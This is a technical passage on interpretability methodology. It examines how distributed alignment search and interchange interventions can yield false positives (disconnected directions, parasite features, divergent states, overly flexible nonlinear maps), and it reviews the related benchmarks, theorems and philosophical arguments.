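DAS can find a variable that no group of whole neurons represents, because a rotated coordinate can combine contributions from every neuron in the layer. It also avoids testing the groups one by one, which soon becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows, since even 16 neurons form 65,536 groups.

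Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network trained on the same-relation task, with random vectors representing the objects. They looked for both intermediate variables, one for each pair. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60 per cent, and guessing would score 50. In the second and third layers, DAS with the same settings reached only 57 and 50 per cent, perhaps because the network had already combined the two relations.

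Each of these figures is the best of three runs on the pairs used to train the rotation, so it is weaker evidence than a held-out score would be. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks, which gives some reassurance, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

A subspace with high IIA may still not represent the variable it seems to. For example, a subspace that seems to record whether two objects match might instead store the objects themselves and leave the comparison to later layers. Geiger and colleagues checked this by searching inside the subspace for the first object's identity. IIA for that identity was only about 51 per cent, so the subspace does seem to record the relation. They got a different result with a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A man is in a taxi" implies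 "A man is in a car". Using DAS, they found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails the other. But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the model had stored the two words together rather than a separate entailment variable.

A researcher using DAS who doesn't know which layer or token carries a variable may have to train a separate rotation for each possibility. *PLOT* (2026) narrows the search by comparing the effects of interventions on the algorithm's variables with the effects of interventions at many places in the network. Another problem is that a learned direction can produce the predicted output by a route the model doesn't normally use, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

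### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis with swaps that should preserve the behaviour rather than change it. The researcher replaces activations with values from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the connection that supposedly carries only "Nobel" could take its value from "Nobel" followed by a random word. The one that supposedly carries only "Peace" could take its value from a random word followed by "Peace". Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis could take their values from any input. If the model still writes "Prize", the two connections probably carry no other information that the behaviour needs.

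Scrubbing many components together can reveal an omission that single swaps would miss. However, a hypothesis under which every detail of the input matters passes trivially, because it allows no replacements. An interchange intervention is harder to pass trivially, because the feature has to produce a particular change.

### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

A swap may succeed because it transfers too much. Replacing the whole activation vector for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo" will probably change the model's answer about the continent from "Europe" to "Asia", but this doesn't show that the researcher has found a feature for continents. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute without changing the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The 3,552 cities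 each have six attributes, including country, language and time zone.

Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent feature should change the answer to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

where Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to its value in the source, and Iso is the share of swaps that leave other attributes unchanged. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

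| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DAS trained also to spare other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected SAE entries | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |

A method that changed nothing would score about 0 per cent on Cause and about 100 per cent on Iso, an average of about 50. The neurons, probe directions and SAE entries therefore did no better overall than leaving the model alone, and even the best method was far from perfect.

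Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute, so its training doesn't penalize directions that also affect other attributes. Training it to leave those other attributes unchanged as well improved both scores. The resulting feature still occupied about 4 per cent of the layer's dimensions, roughly 160 in this model, rather than a single direction.

Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues take the consistent failures as evidence about how the model stores these attributes. This is plausible, since changing a city's country should usually change its language too. But the experiments covered only the last token of each entity's name, and a separate feature might exist elsewhere. Separation improved with depth. For the country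 feature, Iso rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEs' low score on RAVEL could have been due to the particular SAEs tested, which Huang and colleagues had trained on a limited set of sentences. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) repeated the comparison with public SAEs for newer models and a wider range of tasks. One part of MIB tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find a specified variable, using IIA for most tasks.

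Its multiple-choice task shows how a swap can distinguish two closely related variables. A model might first find the position of the correct option and then copy that option's letter. Suppose the correct option is second in the base, with the letter B, and fourth in the source, with the letter Q. If the researcher swaps the position variable, the model should output the letter of the fourth option in the base. If the researcher swaps the answer variable, the model should output Q, even though Q is not an option in the base.

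In the benchmark, a mask, which is a set of on/off switches trained to maximise IIA, selects which neurons or SAE entries to swap. DAS learns its directions from the same kind of training signal. The tests leave out inputs that the model gets wrong, so they provide no evidence about how the model makes its mistakes.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) gives updated results. The table shows the IIA for four variables in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

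| Method | City's continent | City's country | Position of correct option | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with a nonlinear network added in training | 83% (89%) | 70% (78%) | 81% (94%) | Not tested |
| DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected SAE entries | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
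| Whole activation vector | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

Ordinary DAS beat both neurons and SAE entries on all four variables, partly because it can construct new directions, while the other methods have to choose from a fixed set. Comparing neurons with SAE entries is fairer, because both used a trained mask. SAE entries did worse than neurons on all four variables. This is surprising because most of the tests were on the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status. It suggests that a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations does not necessarily isolate the variables that control a particular answer.

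Whole-vector swaps show why a high score in the best layer can mislead. In the multiple-choice task, swapping the whole vector in one of Llama's layers transferred the answer letter perfectly. The vector evidently contained the answer by that layer, but the swap didn't separate the answer from anything else in the vector.

It remains doubtful whether the models use a variable for carrying a one. In Gemma 2, a smaller model, DAS averaged 31 per cent and selected neurons averaged 33 per cent. Mueller and colleagues had earlier described similar results for Gemma as no better than chance. The models may add numbers without using this variable, or they may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

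The team that submitted the nonlinear variant also submitted a simpler version with a single nonlinear function. This version scored 84 per cent for continents and 70 per cent for countries, so the larger nonlinear network gave no advantage on these tasks. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so these gains need further controls.

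## When an intervention succeeds by a route the model does not use

Swapping a feature between inputs can change the output exactly as predicted even though the model never uses that feature. This happens when the swapped direction combines a property that the model represents but does not use with an unrelated quantity that controls the output. The swap then turns a difference in the property into a change in that quantity.

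### A false success in two coordinates

The invented network from the first section stores the subject's gender and number in two neurons and chooses the verb by number alone. Gender, g, is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one. Number, n, is now 0.5 for a plural subject and −0.5 for a singular one, so the network writes a plural verb if n is above 0. Someone proposes the absurd hypothesis that the network writes plural verbs after feminine subjects and singular verbs after masculine ones.

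The base is "The king", with activations (−1, −0.5), and the source is "The queen", with (1, −0.5). Both are singular. We swap the readings along (0.71, 0.71), the direction at 45 degrees to both neurons. The base's reading is −1.06 and the source's is 0.35. Raising the base's reading by the difference, 1.41, adds 1 to each neuron and gives (0, 0.5). The verb turns plural, as the hypothesis predicts, although the gender neuron has no outgoing weight.

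The table shows all four kinds of swap between singular subjects.

| Swap | Result | Verb | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine into masculine | (0, 0.5) | Plural | Plural |
| Masculine into feminine | (0, −1.5) | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine into masculine | (−1, −0.5) | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine into feminine | (1, −0.5) | Singular | Plural |

The intervention falsely succeeds only on swaps between classes, so a researcher who tested only those would report an IIA of 100 per cent. The test in the last row fails because the network doesn't follow the absurd rule on ordinary sentences. A more plausible hypothesis would predict the ordinary outputs correctly, so swaps within a class would not expose it so easily.

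Copying both neurons from "The queen" gives (1, −0.5), and the verb stays singular. Copying only part of this vector has more effect, which is another warning sign because the whole vector contains everything that could be copied from the source.

The example is a numerical version of a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The underlying problem has been known since 2023.

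### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described it with a network that copies a number x to its output. The three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The model computes its output using only the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying the third neuron's value from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping in the source's component along the direction halfway between the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second intervention works because the first neuron differs between the inputs, and the swap uses that difference to activate the second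 neuron, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Their task was the one from the previous section, completing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, and they used DAS to find a direction that encodes whether the answer is the first or the second name. They searched one MLP layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream just after it. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected.

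The table shows the percentage of the model's lead for the correct name that each swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model, on average, scored the wrong name higher.

| What the swap replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

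In the MLP layer, the effect mostly disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole vector slightly increased the model's lead. The direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect without its disconnected part. Later components together read every dimension of the stream, so "disconnected" here means not read by three attention heads known to select the name.

They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the success didn't depend on anything the layer had learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer receives the feature whether or not it uses it, and some direction in its activations will write whatever the later component reads.

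### Is a disconnected part a fault?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". Earlier layers determine which directions vary with the input, and those directions can overlap with ones that later layers ignore. A genuine feature can therefore have a disconnected part too.

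They showed this with the third neuron of the copying network, which does carry the number. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The part (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the neuron's direction.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the swap gives 5 and the third neuron passes, but the illusory direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine neuron's 1.8. So in this network, we can't tell the two apart by removing the disconnected part.

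Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent in the residual stream, so they would say that DAS had found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, and that three such contributions together would be enough to change the answer. They also trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in an experiment on factual recall. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

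Makelov and colleagues conceded that the MLP layer might contain two genuine subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They thought this unlikely, partly because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer in a similar position. The result with random weights seems to me the better argument, since a layer that has learned nothing can hardly contain a learned feature. Both sides agree that the residual stream carries the position of the name. The dispute suggests that a disconnected part is a reason to test a feature further, but not to reject it.

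### When a part does more than the whole

One such test is to swap the whole vector at the same place. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that for small changes, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the gender example, the 45-degree direction raises n by 1 and the direction perpendicular to it lowers n by 1, so swapping the whole vector leaves n unchanged.

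They compared DAS with whole-vector swaps on 78 tasks in six small language models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places, where a place is one layer and one part of the sentence. At 4,300 places, swapping the whole vector had no significant effect in the predicted direction, even when they also swapped another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects at these places were small. The median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input, but one in ten exceeded 43 per cent.

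Much of the excess came from attention. Intervening along a learned direction can make a later token attend more strongly to the altered token, even where swapping the whole vector would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed, 58 per cent of the excess disappeared, while whole-vector swaps kept 90 per cent of their effect.

The main cause of the excess effect was the training objective. DAS's training score normally improves as the predicted answer becomes more likely, so training favours directions that exaggerate the effect. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the network's own effect instead. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that DAS has isolated a feature. An excess also doesn't prove that the direction is spurious, because training can exaggerate the effect of a genuine feature too.

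The comparison works only if the hypothesis predicts that the intervention will produce the source run's output. A hypothesis about the carried 1 in addition predicts an answer that differs from those of both runs, so it needs other checks.

### States the model never reaches by itself

The first swap in the gender example set g to 0, a value no subject produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent. They found that three common methods produce them: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. Even copying a single neuron's value from one natural state into another can produce a divergent state. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate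 of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. It is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that answers "A" if any of three units is active and "B" otherwise. These are its natural inputs:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate units 1 and 2 respectively;
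- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no unit.

The third unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is 0 for all four inputs. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either B input changes the answer to "A". But the first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit, so the intervention produces the predicted answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

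Moving this state to the nearest mixture of the two A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), removes the effect. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. I find the check less decisive than it looks, because an average of natural states can itself be unnatural. The network answers "B" for this mixture, even though it is the average of two A inputs.

The harm may also appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produced the intended answer, "A", in most contexts, but it produced a third answer, "C", when a separate context value was between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, the network produced "C" only when that value exceeded 1.

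To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS based on the distance between the altered vector and the average of natural vectors with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, directions trained with a version of this penalty also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. However, a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that every normally inactive route stays inactive, and the researchers have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

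### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader class of false successes that includes the illusion of Makelov and colleagues. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction controls an output. A parasite feature links the two even though the model processes them independently. The discriminative direction need not be disconnected, since a model may use gender to choose pronouns. The steering direction need not be dormant either, and in the gender example it is the ordinary number neuron.

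They proved that such links exist under three assumptions:

1. Steering: one output follows whenever the reading along some direction is high enough, and the other whenever it is low enough.
2. Discrimination: inputs with and without the property have clearly separated readings along another direction, which is not the same line.
3. Separation: inputs of the same class have similar readings along the discriminative direction, compared with their distance from the steering thresholds.

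The third assumption, in symbols, is

gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d

Here the steering thresholds are ±s and the discriminative readings lie beyond ±d. The gap is the smallest distance between a natural steering reading and a threshold, and max is the largest size of a natural steering reading. The spread is the largest difference between discriminative readings within a class.

Suppose gender readings lie between 0.95 and 1.05 for feminine subjects and between −1.05 and −0.95 for masculine ones, so the spread is 0.1 and d can be 0.9. Let every steering reading be −0.5 and s be 0.1, so the gap is 0.4. The left side is 4 and the right side is 0.33. A map that turns each unit of gender difference into one unit of number then works. A swap between classes moves number by at least 1.9, well past the threshold, while a swap within a class moves it by at most 0.1.

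According to the theorem, whenever the three assumptions hold, some invertible linear map makes the network appear to implement an algorithm in which the property controls the output. It doesn't matter whether the network itself connects them. Such a map can read along one direction and write along another:

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)]w

If r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0.5), swapping "The queen" into "The king" gives (1, 0.5). This is the natural state for "The queens", so a search for divergent states would find nothing wrong.

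A rotation, like the first example in this section, has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify the signal. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the two classes to be further apart relative to the steering readings.

The proof that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged holds only if the model already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. This limitation matters for nonsensical hypotheses. The model doesn't give the gender rule's answers on ordinary inputs, as the last row of the table above shows.

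### Gender that controls verbs, and a carried one

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The map had to make "is" follow "The man next to the counter" and "are" follow "The woman next to the counter". It was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. After the map was trained on 400 sentence pairs, swapping one coordinate strongly shifted the verb on new pairs, most of all in layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

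Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the more flexible map again did better. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation did about as well. At its best layer, it made the predicted verb roughly 12 times as likely relative to the other verb. Ordinary DAS, which uses a rotation, may therefore also succeed by routes the model does not use, although the paper leaves open what happened in GPT-2 medium.

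Nobody would propose that English models choose verbs by gender. The carried one in addition is a more troubling case because researchers had considered it a plausible variable. Rotations don't isolate it well in Llama 3.1-8B, as the previous section described, but the more flexible map isolated it with high accuracy at layer 20.

Two results suggest that this feature is parasitic. First, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by an amount from 1 to 9, instead of by 10, depending on whether there was a carry. Accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent for every amount. A variable that adds 7 when there is a carry is useless for addition, so the success with 10 is no evidence that the model uses a variable that adds 10.

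Second, removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random subspaces of the same size gave 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. The drop is a little larger than this variation, so the subspace may contribute slightly, but the model can evidently add without it. The model could still represent the carried one in some other form, perhaps one that no linear map can isolate.

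I find the first result more convincing because it shows directly that the method would have succeeded with a false hypothesis. A similar test on sentiment supports the same conclusion. Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the map used the topic, entertainment or food, to control whether the model labelled the sentiment positive or negative. On new sentences, swaps between topics made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other. Swaps within a topic also shifted the answer, though they should have changed nothing.

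### Plots of parasitic and faithful features

Because the map swaps a coordinate within a plane, Sutter and colleagues could plot the intervention's effect across that plane. They laid a grid over it, moved a randomly chosen test sentence to each grid point and recorded how the output changed. They then added the sentences' natural positions to the plot.

For the gender rule, masculine and feminine sentences form two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lie in a region where the output doesn't change. The verb becomes more singular or plural along the other diagonal. The plot for addition looks similar, with one region that raises the answer by 10 and another that lowers it by 10. The natural difference between the inputs is perpendicular to the direction that controls the output, and only the swap connects the two.

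As a control, they trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement. Singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

The right angle is a useful sign, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient, because two directions can overlap even if the model processes them independently, and they can be almost perpendicular for a genuine feature. At the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between the average change that an input difference causes and the direction that the output reads. The median was about 80 degrees, although copying the whole state there always transfers the full effect. In a space with many dimensions, most of a genuine change may have nothing to do with the answer. Checking where the natural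 inputs lie is therefore more informative than measuring the angle alone.

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses, because self-repair can hide the loss. It can also make an unused feature look important, because removing a parasitic direction can remove part of a steering direction that the model needs. If we project the 45-degree direction out of "The king", (−1, −0.5) becomes (−0.25, 0.25), and the verb wrongly turns plural. A researcher might take this as proof that gender matters. Ablation can't test the gender rule in Pythia, because the model never follows that rule.

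### A checklist for false positives

A faithful feature should pass the tests below that apply to it, though passing them all is not proof.

| Suspicion | Test |
|---|---|
| The map could have linked any property to this output | Train it in the same way on a rule that the model can't be using, such as "add 7 if there is a carry" |
| The swap works only between classes | Include pairs from the same class and check that the output stays as predicted |
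| Training has exaggerated the effect | Swap the whole vector at the same place, if the hypothesis predicts the source's output |
| The signal comes from a part that later layers ignore | Repeat the swap without that part, and try the search with random weights in the layer |
| The swap activates a normally silent route | Compare the altered states with natural ones, look for newly active units and repeat the swap in other contexts |
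| The property and the output have separate directions | Plot the plane and see whether each class lies in its own output region |
| The model can do the task without the feature | Remove it, compare with random subspaces of the same size and check for self-repair |

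## How flexible the mapping may be, and whether there is one right decomposition

In the previous section, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made a language model appear to choose verbs by gender. Such an alignment map is an invertible function that converts a network's activations into the coordinates where researchers look for an algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. But if researchers may use any invertible map, they can match a network to every algorithm that gives the same answers, so a successful match provides no evidence about how the network works.

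### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
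5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. A ReLU can make two inputs indistinguishable, but Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinguishable if rounding is ignored. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose output layer can never make some token the most likely, though this seems to be rare.

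The invented network from the first section shows how the proof works. Its activations are (g, n), where gender g is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, and number n is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The network writes a plural verb if n is positive and ignores g. A roundabout algorithm could instead compute X = g × n and write a plural verb if g × X is positive. It would always choose the right verb, because g × g = 1, so g × X = n.

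The algorithm predicts that giving "The king" the value of X from "The queen" will make the verb plural, even though both subjects are singular. For "The king" g is −1, and for "The queen" X is 1 × −1 = −1, so g × X is 1 after the swap. Copying either neuron, or both, leaves the verb singular. To get the predicted result, we give each of the four subjects an index and write it in both of the new coordinates.

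| Subject | Activations | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| The king | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| The queen | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| The kings | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| The queens | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

Copying the first coordinate of "The queen" into "The king" gives (2, 1), which no subject produces. The map has to turn this pair back into activations, and we may choose any vector not already assigned to another pair. We choose (0, 5), which makes the network write a plural verb. We can map each of the 12 such mixed pairs to a vector that gives the predicted verb. All 16 swaps then succeed, so IIA is 100 per cent.

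The general proof follows the same plan. Each new coordinate identifies the whole input, which is possible because the inputs can be numbered and no two share an activation vector. After a swap, the coordinates therefore identify both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The map is in effect a look-up table of these answers, and the third assumption guarantees a vector that produces each one.

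A false match does not require a map as complicated as a look-up table. In this example, a short formula works just as well. In the coordinates (g, g × n), "The king" is (−1, 1) and "The queen" is (1, −1). Copying the second coordinate from "The queen" into "The king" gives (−1, −1), which corresponds to the activations (−1, 1), the natural state for "The kings".

### Random networks that pass the test

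A suitable map could exist without gradient descent finding it. To test whether one can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps on the task with two pairs of objects. Linear maps had done much worse on this task in the last layer than in the first. These nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map.

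They then tried networks with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs, where guessing would score about 50. One algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step, had an IIA near 50 per cent with every map, even in trained networks. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

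Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, and they looked for a variable that records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent in models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the answers must come from the map. Their inability to do it also violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

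The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The table shows how well maps of different complexity performed throughout its training.

| Alignment map | IIA |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
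| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. A simple map may miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated form, while a flexible one can find variables that aren't there. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes and never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

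Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules). For example, a rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can label its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. To match the rock to a machine that alternates between A and B, we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA. The philosopher Shagrir recounts a similar claim by John Searle, that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

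Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that an implementation must also match the machine in circumstances that didn't arise. The rock matched it only during those seven minutes, and a slight change in the rock's surroundings might have sent it through different states. If the machine has a further state C that it didn't enter during that time, nothing about the rock corresponds to what the machine would have done from C.

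But Chalmers also showed that this requirement is easier to meet than it seems. One device might output zero for every number it receives, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero. If the first device also has a record of all its inputs and a dial with enough settings to stand for any states not otherwise reached, we can match each possible record to the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs. The match holds for every sequence of inputs, so the first device counts as testing for primes. A network whose activations identify its input contains such a record, which is why the second assumption matters in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

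Chalmers's solution was to require that a machine state have several components, each of which corresponds to a separate physical region and can vary independently. Interchange interventions test for this kind of independence. But an alignment map lets each component depend on every neuron in a layer, so the components no longer correspond to separate regions. Requiring separate regions would limit researchers to groups of whole neurons and exclude the distributed features they can find using rotations.

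In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to counterfactuals, or what would have happened under different conditions. Bishop's argument is about whether running a program could be enough for having a mind. Interpretability researchers need counterfactuals because they want to predict the results of changes to a network.

### Implementation without explanation

In their philosophical account of computation, Geiger and colleagues call the new theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, though they largely accept it. They hold that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on the chosen class of maps. Even a strange map gives researchers some control, because it specifies which activations to set to get each result the algorithm predicts. But they think it can be true that a network implements an algorithm without this explaining much.

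One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit computes d₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and computes the final answer d₂ directly from all four inputs. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when d₁ = d₂, so recoding the circuit's states gives a variable for that match. This is the same method as using g × n as a coordinate.

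Suppose a child can do this task with shapes and with smiling or frowning faces. The child may judge each pair separately and then compare the judgements. If so, a child who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because only the judgement about the second pair has to change. We would have much less reason to expect this if the child's method resembled the recoded circuit.

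Geiger and colleagues argue that we usually want this kind of prediction from an explanation. Researchers observe only a small sample of a model's behaviour, they want to know how it will respond to further training, and tasks such as summarising a text have no exact boundaries. A description that does not reflect how the network itself works is unlikely to help with any of this. The maps we should allow may therefore differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

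Geiger and colleagues are also reassured that the maps the theorem guarantees were hard to find, even with reversible networks. But this was true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. Suitable maps for the other algorithms were quite easy to learn.

### Whether held-out tests are enough

Testing a map on new inputs cannot rule out every false map, because the theorem's map works for every possible input. But a researcher has to learn the map from limited examples, and a look-up table learned this way should fail on inputs that were not among those examples.

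Whether the map fails depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The perfect scores in random Pythia models came from held-out sentences, so an ordinary held-out test is too easy. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on sets of names with no overlap, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

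A good test set should differ from the training set in a way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. For example, a variable that encodes the order of names should also work with new names. But failure on new names doesn't prove that the variable is absent, because a flexible map can overfit even when the variable exists. Training simple and flexible maps on the same split, in both trained and random models, would help distinguish overfitting from a missing variable.

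There is some evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used such variables to predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, the unfamiliar versions might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The predictions worked on versions where other methods could fail. This supports the view that the variables are part of how the model solves the task.

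### The case for linear maps

Most researchers limit the map's flexibility by requiring it to be linear, and justify this with the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which linear directions represent all the features a network uses, from a weak form, in which they represent some.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives several reasons to expect linear features. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which can read and write directions with little distortion. The regular rescaling of activations may also favour storing information in a vector's direction instead of its length. Researchers have repeatedly found single directions for properties such as sentiment and refusal and used them to change models' behaviour. But the paper calls the strong claim "almost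 certainly false" for transformer language models.

Storing a feature linearly is also different from reading it linearly, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this distinction precise. In the opposite pairs described earlier, the storage is linear but accurate reading needs a ReLU. Even when both storage and reading are linear, a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, so needing to store many features is not by itself a reason to expect nonlinear codes.

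The Pythia experiment also seems to support using linear maps, because their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, while flexible maps succeeded before the model had learned anything. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. A method that assumes linear features is also a poor test of whether features are linear.

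### Circles, helices and onions

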